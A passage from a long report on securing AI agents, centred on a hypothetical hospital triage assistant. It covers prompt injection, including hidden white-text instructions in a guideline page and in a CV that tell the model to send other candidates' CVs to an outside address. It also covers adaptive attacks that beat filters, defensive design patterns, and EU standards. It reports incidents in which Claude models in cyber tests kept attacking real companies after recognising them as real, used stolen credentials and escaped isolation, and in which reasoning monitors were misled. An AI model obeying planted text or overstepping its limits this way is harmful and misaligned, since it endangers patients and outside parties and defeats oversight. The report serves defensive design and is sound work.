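One always equals one, so the database returns every patient's booking. This is SQL injection, named after the language of the commands. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname (`surname = ?`) and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the surname, so it can only compare whatever the person typed with the surnames on file.

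A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Its input is a single sequence of tokens, and it predicts each new token from all the tokens before it. Developers can put markers around a web page and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them, which the right wording may overcome. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's NCSC, David C argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

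The assistant's purpose makes the separation even harder. A surname doesn't need to affect the command, but the hospital wants the guidelines to affect what the model does. Genuine guidelines also contain many instructions, such as "refer patients with chest pain at rest immediately", which the model has to follow while ignoring the sentence in white letters.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that can be tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the hospital could not tolerate the remaining risk, it might be better off not using a language model for that job.

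### Training and filters

Developers train models to resist injected instructions, and many add filters that inspect text before the model acts on it. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. The security company Gray Swan held a public competition with AI companies and British and American government institutes, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

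Gray Swan built a fixed benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from its competitions. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that an attacker succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with up to 15. Among other companies' models, the success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2% for the most resistant and between 24% and 53% for most.

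OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model differently, so its figures are not comparable with these, but they do show that an attack's route affects its chance of success. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks through the chat succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. The guideline page is an example of such hidden attacks.

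A fixed benchmark measures success rates for existing attacks, and an attacker who adapts succeeds much more often. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios against an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without a filter for injected text and 2.05% with one. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the filter and 12.80% with it. Even with the filter, the stronger version succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

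Anthropic considers this test easier for attackers than real conditions, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk detection when they try repeatedly. That is reasonable, but the hospital's attacker gets a new attempt each time the assistant reads the page for another patient.

Without the filter, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard against the misuse of AI for hacking had redirected about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The hacking safeguard had therefore made the system more vulnerable to these attacks, and testing Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed this.

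Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It learned only whether an injection had succeeded, and another language model used that result to revise the text, six times in all. One of the ten defences they tested was PIGuard, a filter built to recognise injections. It had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the hospital should not expect that rate from a current one. The rise from zero is still a reason not to rely on a fixed test.

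PIGuard did worst when users left the most to outside text. It missed 17.3% of adapted attacks when the request spelled out the action and its details, but 54.2% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document called for, because the injection could then pass as ordinary content without looking like a command. Triage is close to the second case, since the patient describes symptoms and the guideline largely determines what should happen next.

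Filters also remove information the agent needs. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half when there was no attack. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid following an injected instruction either by treating it as data or by dropping the text, and that most benchmarks count both as success. At the hospital, a defence that silently dropped "do not wait for test results before referring these patients" could harm someone despite a perfect security score.

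### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to build the system so that they can do little. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six system designs that achieve this at least in part.

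| Pattern | How the hospital could use it | What the altered page could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, but the model cannot use guidelines |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the page | Change the details of a call, such as the slot |
| Map-reduce | A separate model rates each guideline's advice, and ordinary software combines the ratings | Distort one rating |
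| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, reads the page | Distort what the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the page, and the program then runs | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the patient's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence the answer, since this pattern guards against the patient's message |

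The hospital could combine several of them:

1. A planning model reads the patient's message and calls for a triage rating and a booking. It never receives any text from the web.
2. A second model, with no tools, reads the guideline page and a list of symptoms. Software accepts only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" as its answer.
3. Ordinary software finds the first free slot for that rating.
4. The appointment server checks that the booking is for the patient in the current session.

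The second model can output only one of three words, so it can't pass on the attacker's link. The page also can't make the system choose the last appointment of the month, but it can still cause chest pain to be rated "routine". Of the six patterns, only the action-selector prevents that, because its model never reads the guidelines. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that planning in advance has a similar limit. In their example, an assistant emails someone's schedule to their boss, and a malicious calendar entry can change what the email contains but not who receives it.

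Tracking where data came from helps with part of this. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model writes a program in a restricted version of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted recipients. If the program computes a value from two others, the result inherits the labels of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and blocks any call that would violate it.

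For example, the hospital could set fixed rules for dangerous symptoms and add a policy that a rating derived from a web page may raise a patient's urgency above the level those rules set, but never lower it. The altered page could then no longer delay the chest pain patient. An attacker could still mark minor complaints as urgent and use up the urgent slots, a less dangerous attack that reduces availability. Someone at the hospital also has to write the policies, and a mistake in one can make the original attack possible again.

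Permission checks outside the model, such as the one on the appointment server, are useful whichever pattern the hospital chooses. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can edit the guideline page, so a model that has read it should have no more rights than an anonymous visitor, and a separate part of the system has to book appointments.

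Asking a person to approve each action is another outside check. It suits rare and serious actions, such as cancelling an operation. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions. A receptionist who confirms 300 bookings a day, for example, will probably stop reading them.

### How much usefulness this costs

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated settings, such as a bank account or a travel site, while some of the data they read contains prompt injections. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

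Ma and colleagues got less favourable results when they compared CaMeL with nine other defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Another architectural defence, DRIFT, reduced the share of tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%.

Two lighter designs reduce performance by at most seven percentage points. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call for a given request, and ROPE blocks sensitive details, such as a payee's account number, unless they can be traced to the user. With either design, no more than 11% of attacks succeeded on any type of task. Ma and several of the same colleagues developed ROPE, so an independent comparison would be useful.

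AgentDojo's scores for usefulness during an attack are too low in some cases, because the injection makes the user's task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill after the injection has replaced the bill's text. Even an agent that resisted the attack could not complete that task. The figures above are unaffected because they come from runs without attacks.

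The hospital would probably lose less than these benchmarks suggest. AgentDojo's agents have to plan for many different requests, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees. The triage assistant does one job, so its developers can write and test the sequence of steps themselves and use the model only for the parts that need language.

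### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The assistant still has to connect to the appointment system. Without a common method, the supplier would need a different connection for every assistant. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides such a method. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

The supplier runs an MCP server, and the hospital's software includes an MCP client. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input format. The client puts the descriptions into the model's input. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a structured request, the server carries it out, and the result goes into the model's input.

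For servers reached over the web, MCP bases authorisation on OAuth, an IETF framework that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. In the November 2025 version of the protocol, it works like this:

1. The client contacts the appointment server without permission. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorisation details.
2. The client uses these to find the authorisation server, where the user logs in and approves the access.
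3. The authorisation server issues a token, a temporary digital pass that is valid only for the appointment server.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the appointment server checks that the token was meant for it.

The appointment server must not pass the token to any other service. To get data from a laboratory, for instance, it needs a separate token. Otherwise one compromised server could use its customers' tokens elsewhere.

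MCP leaves much to the people who implement it. Authorisation is optional. The supplier decides how finely to divide permissions, so a single permission called "bookings" could cover reading, moving and cancelling every appointment. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

The protocol also does not separate instructions from data. Tool descriptions and results both enter the model's input as text, so a malicious server can hide an injection in either, and a valid token does not prevent this. A server can change a description even after the hospital has approved it. The hospital's client could keep a hash of the approved descriptions and stop if they change, but it would still have to treat every result as untrusted.

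### Whose authority an agent uses

When the assistant books an appointment, it acts for a patient. The simplest method is impersonation, in which the assistant gets the same access as the patient, and the appointment server can't tell which of them made a request. Under delegation, the token names both. The IETF's standard for exchanging tokens, RFC 8693, has defined a way to do this since 2020. The hospital's token could contain the following:

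| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The patient in the current conversation |
| Actor | The triage assistant |
| Audience | The appointment server |
| Scope | Reserve one free slot |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

Like a separate booking account, this token limits a deceived assistant to booking a bad slot for the current patient. It proves that the assistant is allowed to book for this patient, but not that the patient wanted that slot. The hospital can still use it to find all the assistant's bookings and correct them.

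Delegation gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the supplier replaces its appointment server with an agent that contacts other clinics' agents to find a free specialist. A token under RFC 8693 can list the earlier agents in the chain, but a server must base its access decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor. The earlier agents are listed for information only, so the list is more useful to an investigator than to the server.

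Setting each agent's permissions correctly may also not be enough. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, the triage assistant is allowed to read symptoms but not to contact outsiders, while the supplier's agent can contact outsiders but has no access to medical records. If the assistant writes the symptoms in a booking's comment field, the supplier's agent can send them to another clinic without either agent exceeding its permissions. The paper deliberately includes threats not yet widely observed, so it is more useful for designing systems than for estimating how often such failures happen.

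### Standards bodies begin work on agents

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and asked how they should identify agents, limit their access and record their actions. The paper sets no requirements, and NIST has not yet published its control overlays for agents.

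The IETF already maintains much of what agents need, including OAuth and a working group on workload identity, which gives each running program its own short-lived credentials instead of a shared password. Engineers have submitted drafts that apply these methods to agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and it has no formal standing until the IETF adopts and approves it, so a supplier that claims to follow an "IETF draft" may be following one company's proposal.

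ITU-T's security group, Study Group 17, has the broadest ambitions. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, the group's chair, Arnaud Taddei, compares standardising security for AI agents to developing the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model four decades ago. The OSI model divides network communication into seven layers, from electrical signals up to applications, so that engineers can standardise one layer without redesigning the others. Taddei warns that no model exists for securing agents in an interoperable way, and wants an "entire trust framework" that keeps people in control. By March 2026, the group was setting up a team on AI security, Question 16/17, and merging two others that work on digital identity for agents.

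The comparison is useful because agents lack agreed layers. When a prompt injection leads an agent to misuse a tool and make a booking, no standard specifies which component should have stopped it. The history of OSI is also a caution, because engineers still use its vocabulary but the internet runs mostly on rival protocols that were already working when the OSI standards arrived. MCP has a similar head start over any future standard for agent layers.

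ITU experts have disagreed about when to standardise. Taddei thinks that now is a good time. ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* summarises a workshop talk that used the Cynefin framework, which sorts problems into clear, complicated, complex and chaotic. The speaker placed agents between chaotic and complex, where standards are premature or at least somewhat early. Both views are defensible if they apply to different kinds of standards. Delegated tokens and logs rest on methods that have worked for years, but nobody yet knows enough to standardise a defence inside the model against injection.

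### Tests that reached the real internet

Incidents that came to light in July 2026 show what can happen when an agent's limits exist only in its prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the computers were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

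A search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and obtained access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used a security company's stolen credentials to go further into that company's systems.
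- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, after a wider search, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. It also revised its July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that everything they found was simulated. It now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

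Nobody had planted hostile text, so these incidents were not prompt injections, but they matter for agent design because the boundary failed in the same place as in a prompt injection. The sentence about having no internet access was only text in the model's input and had no effect on the network. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

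Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which persuaded the monitors as well. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules the company now asks outside testers to follow. Cybersecurity tests should run with no internet access by default and connect only to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should still state the limits, but as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

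Even a properly closed network can have flaws that let a model out. The July review began because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model try to break out, under close supervision, before the real test starts.

The hospital can apply the same lesson with an ordinary firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic from the assistant's server except to the appointment system and an approved list of guideline sites. Before each release, staff can try to connect from that server to a blocked address and confirm that the connection fails. The system prompt can also tell the assistant to use only approved sites, but the firewall has to block other traffic even when the model doesn't follow that instruction.

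## 2024 to 2026: European law and the standards meant to support it

So far, nothing has required the hospital to install that firewall. If the hospital is in the EU, the AI Act will soon limit this freedom. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or emergency patient triage. As in the 2023 guidelines, the hospital is the assistant's provider, so it has most of the duties.

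### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions for cybersecurity must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

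Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty covers it, because someone who edits a guideline page to change the assistant's ratings is an unauthorised third party altering its outputs. The duty fits a dishonest hospital employee less well, since an employee is hardly a third party.

The article contains no figures. A provider can decide for itself what is "appropriate" and defend the decision to the authorities, or it can follow a harmonised standard. The second route works like this:

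1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard.
2. A technical committee writes a draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses the finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
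6. From then on, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A provider may still comply in another way, and an authority can still show that a particular system is insecure. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof". ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223, gives no presumption under the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it.

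### Two missed deadlines and one standard

The Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and in June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August. They missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request and asked the AI committee, JTC 21, to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. When a draft skips the vote, the committee deals with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on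 CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

This saves months, but a draft could go to publication with a real gap that a national body had already found. If the Commission cited that edition, providers would get a presumption of conformity from it while the committee worked on the correction.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Sources date it differently because they refer to different steps. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October as the day it became applicable as a harmonised standard.

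EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It covers how an organisation controls and documents its work on AI, so it has much the same limit that Bezombes and colleagues noted for ISO 9001 in 2023. The hospital could follow it carefully and still have no presumption that its assistant resists attacks.

### The postponement

By then the law itself had changed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

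| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Official Journal dates Parliament's vote on the regulation to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. The research service's timeline instead gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it. The presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July. The Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old dates.

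The triage assistant may belong in both rows, because Annex III lists emergency patient triage and software that assesses symptoms can also be a medical device. The regulation specifies the assessment procedure for such cases (the one in the medical device law), but the hospital would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

The regulation also rewrote a rule on suppliers. Whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, as the hospital's base model probably is. If so, the hospital will in principle be entitled to an agreement with the developer whose model it downloaded. Breaches of the rule can now lead to fines. The regulation does not explain how a developer should arrange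 these agreements when its model has been downloaded anonymously a million times.

### From circumstances to measures

The standard meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC sent out for enquiry in May 2026. Its main clauses form a chain. At the hospital, one pass through the chain might go as follows:

1. Circumstances: the assistant reads medical guidelines from web pages that outsiders can edit, and its ratings affect how soon patients see a doctor.
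2. Vulnerability: the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Threat: someone adds hidden instructions to a page about chest pain.
4. Risk: the staff estimate how likely this is and how badly it could harm a patient, then decide whether the risk is relevant.
5. Measure: ordinary software prevents any rating based on a web page from lowering a patient's urgency.

The provider then has to test the measures and document every step. Separate subclauses cover the links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so an assessor should be able to trace any measure back to the reason for it and spot any threat or measure that lacks a counterpart.

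The draft's results go into the provider's overall risk management system rather than a separate one. Another unfinished standard, prEN 18228, covers that overall system.

### Five verbs

The draft sorts measures for each of the five problems named in Article 15(5) under the article's five verbs. It defines "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempted one, and "control" as limiting or containing the consequences over time. The measures below use the example of the dishonest clerk's 200 false records to illustrate how the verbs differ, and do not come from the draft.

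| Verb | Possible measure against the clerk |
|---|---|
| Prevent | A second employee approves each batch of records before the neighbouring hospital sends it |
| Detect | Staff check whether the patients in the records also appear in treatment and billing systems |
| Respond | The hospital reduces the assistant's ratings to suggestions that a nurse reviews |
| Resolve | Staff remove the false records and tune the model again from a clean copy |
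| Control | A fixed rule keeps chest pain from ever being "non-urgent", whatever the model's output |

The last row matters most if the others fail. Research on poisoning gives little reason to trust detection alone, and a provider that has to fill in all five rows must do more than buy a filter. However, the rows apply only "where appropriate", so a provider may argue that some don't suit its system.

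### Generative models in the draft

The draft has about eleven pages of measures against the five named problems. A single clause of about a page covers threats to generative models, including language models, and it isn't divided by the five verbs. The draft also lists red teaming and tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model exploitation, but it has no separate heading for prompt injection tests.

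The draft's definitions partly make up for this. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning covers data that a system retrieves while in use. The altered guideline page would therefore count as both indirect prompt injection and data poisoning, so the hospital could apply the fuller set of measures against poisoning. If the page contained false medical advice but no instructions, it would count only as data poisoning.

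Agents are a harder case. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examined how the Act and the draft standards of January 2026 apply to agents, and noted that neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category, because the Act regulates AI systems of any architecture. They argue that a standard for Article 15 has to deal with an agent's privileges in the system's architecture, outside the generative model, as David C and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also advised. But the main surveys of attacks on agents came out too late for the drafters to use, and none of the clause headings in the May draft mentions agents, tools or permissions.

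Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. This follows fairly directly from the Act, which requires a provider to show that the system it assessed is the system in use.

### What the draft leaves out or makes flexible

The draft covers only cybersecurity specific to AI, although conventional requirements for servers, networks and ordinary software "remain applicable". This limit is reasonable because committees have already written many standards on these subjects, and a second version could conflict with them. But Article 15(5) applies to the whole system. If an intruder logs in to an unpatched server and replaces the tuned weights, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying it followed prEN 18282, because any presumption of conformity would not cover the server.

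The draft also makes allowances for techniques that do not yet work well. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable" for a type of system, the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. For instance, the hospital has never had its base model's training data, so it can't be certain of finding poisoned records there. It could explain this, test the model for backdoors as far as possible, and limit what the assistant can do.

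Without this allowance, the standard would require things nobody can deliver. The risk is that the provider, which has a financial interest in the answer, makes the first judgement about what is attainable. A good justification would name the missing technique, explain why it was unattainable and show how the alternative reduces the same risk. The draft has a clause on acceptance criteria for tests, but it is unclear whether those criteria could settle a disputed case.

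### An enquiry without a published result

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 in CEN-CENELEC's project record. The Serbian standards institute's entry, *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (ISS, 2026), gives 6 July as the closing date, while Germany's DIN (2026) took comments until 15 July. Neither entry includes the result of the vote. In October, the European Parliament's research service still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

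The next step depends on the missing vote result. Nannini and colleagues report that six of the most delayed drafts can skip the formal vote. prEN 18282 is probably one of them, since it was among the six main drafts that had not reached enquiry at the start of the year. If the result was negative, the committee would have to revise the text first.

In June, prEN 18282 was scheduled for publication on 12 January 2027. After EN 18286 was adopted in July, the Commission took about three months to cite it. If prEN 18282 appeared on time and the Commission worked at the same speed, providers of Annex III systems would have a usable harmonised standard in mid-April 2027, seven and a half months before the rules apply. Both earlier deadlines are reasons for some caution about that date.

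### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, such as connected door locks, routers, browsers and password managers. Manufacturers must design each product for an appropriate level of security, ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates, and keep a software bill of materials. Since September 2026, they have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The rest of the law applies from 11 December 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. That is nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

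The Cyber Resilience Act makes security by design a condition of sale for ordinary software, which Lai and Spring could only urge in 2023. In EN 40000, the series of standards for the act, part 1-1 defines the vocabulary and part 1-2 sets out principles for cyber resilience. Both parts passed their formal vote in early October 2026 (IBF Solutions, 2026). According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, publication followed on 18 November, and more than 30 further standards are in preparation.

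The principles cover a product's whole life, from design and production to maintenance and decommissioning. They are deliberately generic, and later standards will add detailed requirements for particular types of product. ETSI is writing 17 of these, for products such as operating systems, firewalls and routers. Another part of the EN 40000 series, on handling vulnerabilities, was still a draft when its enquiry closed in March.

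For products under both laws, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act contains a shortcut. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements too.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

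Regulation 2026/1744 also added the rule to the AI Act, so that providers are more likely to notice it, without changing how the two laws interact. Without the third condition, a manufacturer could secure its login page and update server, ignore data poisoning and still claim to comply with Article 15. A manufacturer that uses the shortcut must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness.

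This shortcut does not apply to the triage assistant. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the medical device regulation, and the hospital does not sell its assistant anyway.

### One product under both laws

A company sells a recruitment program that employers install on their own computers. It reads CVs, ranks candidates, arranges interviews through a calendar and sends emails. Hiring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and installed software with a network connection is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

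| Subject | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level of security | Appropriate to the circumstances and risks | Appropriate to the risks |
| Attacks on data and models | Named in Article 15(5) | Part of the general risk assessment |
| Unauthorised access | Part of the general duty of resilience | A specific requirement |
| Records | Logs of the system's operation; technical documentation | Logs of security-relevant activity; technical documentation; bill of materials |
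| After sale | Monitoring; reports of serious incidents | Security updates; reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |

Much of the work overlaps, so the company can analyse threats once, keep one set of technical documents, and use the same logs to investigate both biased rankings and break-ins. It still needs two reporting procedures, because a stolen password and an unfair rejection are different kinds of incident.

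Suppose a candidate submits a CV with a line of white text instructing the model to rank this CV first and email the other candidates' CVs to an outside address. The model follows the instruction. The email program then checks the account's password, encrypts the connection and sends the message, as it should. The conventional controls detect no fault because nobody has broken in.

The AI standard addresses the other half of the problem, the model's tendency to follow the white text, which is a weakness of language models. Because of this weakness, the company still has to decide, through ordinary permissions, what the email tool may do after the model has read a stranger's document. The company could, for example, allow the tool to send messages only to the candidate concerned, using fixed templates.

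Neither set of standards clearly covers this connection. The EN 40000 principles are generic, AI applications are not among the product categories that Nannini and colleagues list for ETSI's 17 standards, and prEN 18282 excludes conventional security. A careful company could derive the right permissions by treating the model as an untrusted component under EN 40000 or by listing tool misuse as a risk under prEN 18282, but a company could also follow both and leave access to the email account unrestricted.

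Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request standards that would let companies comply with both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I at once. The Cyber Resilience Act is not one of those laws, so the new standards don't have to address the recruitment program's problem.

### ISO/IEC 27090

The international guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, is not limited by these legal boundaries. A joint committee of ISO and IEC began work on it in 2022 and published it in October 2026. It explains how attackers can compromise AI systems at each stage of their life cycle, how this could affect an organisation, and how to detect and reduce the threats.

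One main clause covers applying ordinary information security, the next covers types of compromise, and the last covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. These interactions matter, for example, when secure aggregation is combined with defences against poisoning. The standard describes at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection, in about a page each.

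Annex A matches attacks to life-cycle stages and assets, much as ETSI tried to do in 2020. Annex B describes AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, so it comes closer to the recruitment program's problem than prEN 18282 does. Annex C is about federated learning.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and sets no requirements to certify against. Following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. On its web page about the standard, the consultancy IsecT objects that ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards accidents and insiders. A hospital that used it as its only checklist might give too little thought to risks from its own staff, even if it prepared well for outside hackers.

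prEN 18282 adapts its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so two committees now describe that attack in nearly the same terms. This helps with terminology, the first gap that Bezombes and colleagues listed.

### Was the delay justified?

According to the regulation, the rules were postponed mainly because the standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were late. Keeping the original date would have raised costs more than was justified. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the change as a way to prevent legal uncertainty.

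This argument is persuasive for cybersecurity. The enquiry on prEN 18282 closed in July 2026, less than a month before the original date for Annex III systems. Providers would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant without a finished standard, and authorities in different countries could have judged the same measure differently. A small company might have paid for an assessment in 2026 and then had to redo the work when the standard appeared.

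Critics object for opposite reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. On this view, standards are late because the rules are hard to put into practice, and companies will face the same rules in December 2027.

The security objection to the postponement is that attackers can target high-risk systems for another 12 to 16 months, and some for much longer, while no binding duty under Article 15 applies to them. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting them. Its maker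 would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the program safer, because that would make the full rules apply. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption is harder to defend than the new dates. Without standards, a provider might need more time to prove compliance, but that doesn't justify exempting a product from the duty indefinitely because it launched just before the deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover some of these products, but not the hospital's assistant.

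Much of the work also doesn't depend on prEN 18282. The hospital can restrict its assistant's booking rights and outgoing traffic before the committee finishes the standard. The parts that needed a standard are those where experts still disagree, such as how many attacks a model should withstand in testing. More time will help with those only if the research improves before the new dates.

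## Testing and certification: what an assessor can verify at the end of 2026

An assessor who visits the hospital can check whether a process exists, whether a mechanism is in place, and whether the system resists attack. Each check needs different evidence.

| Check | What the assessor does | Does an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
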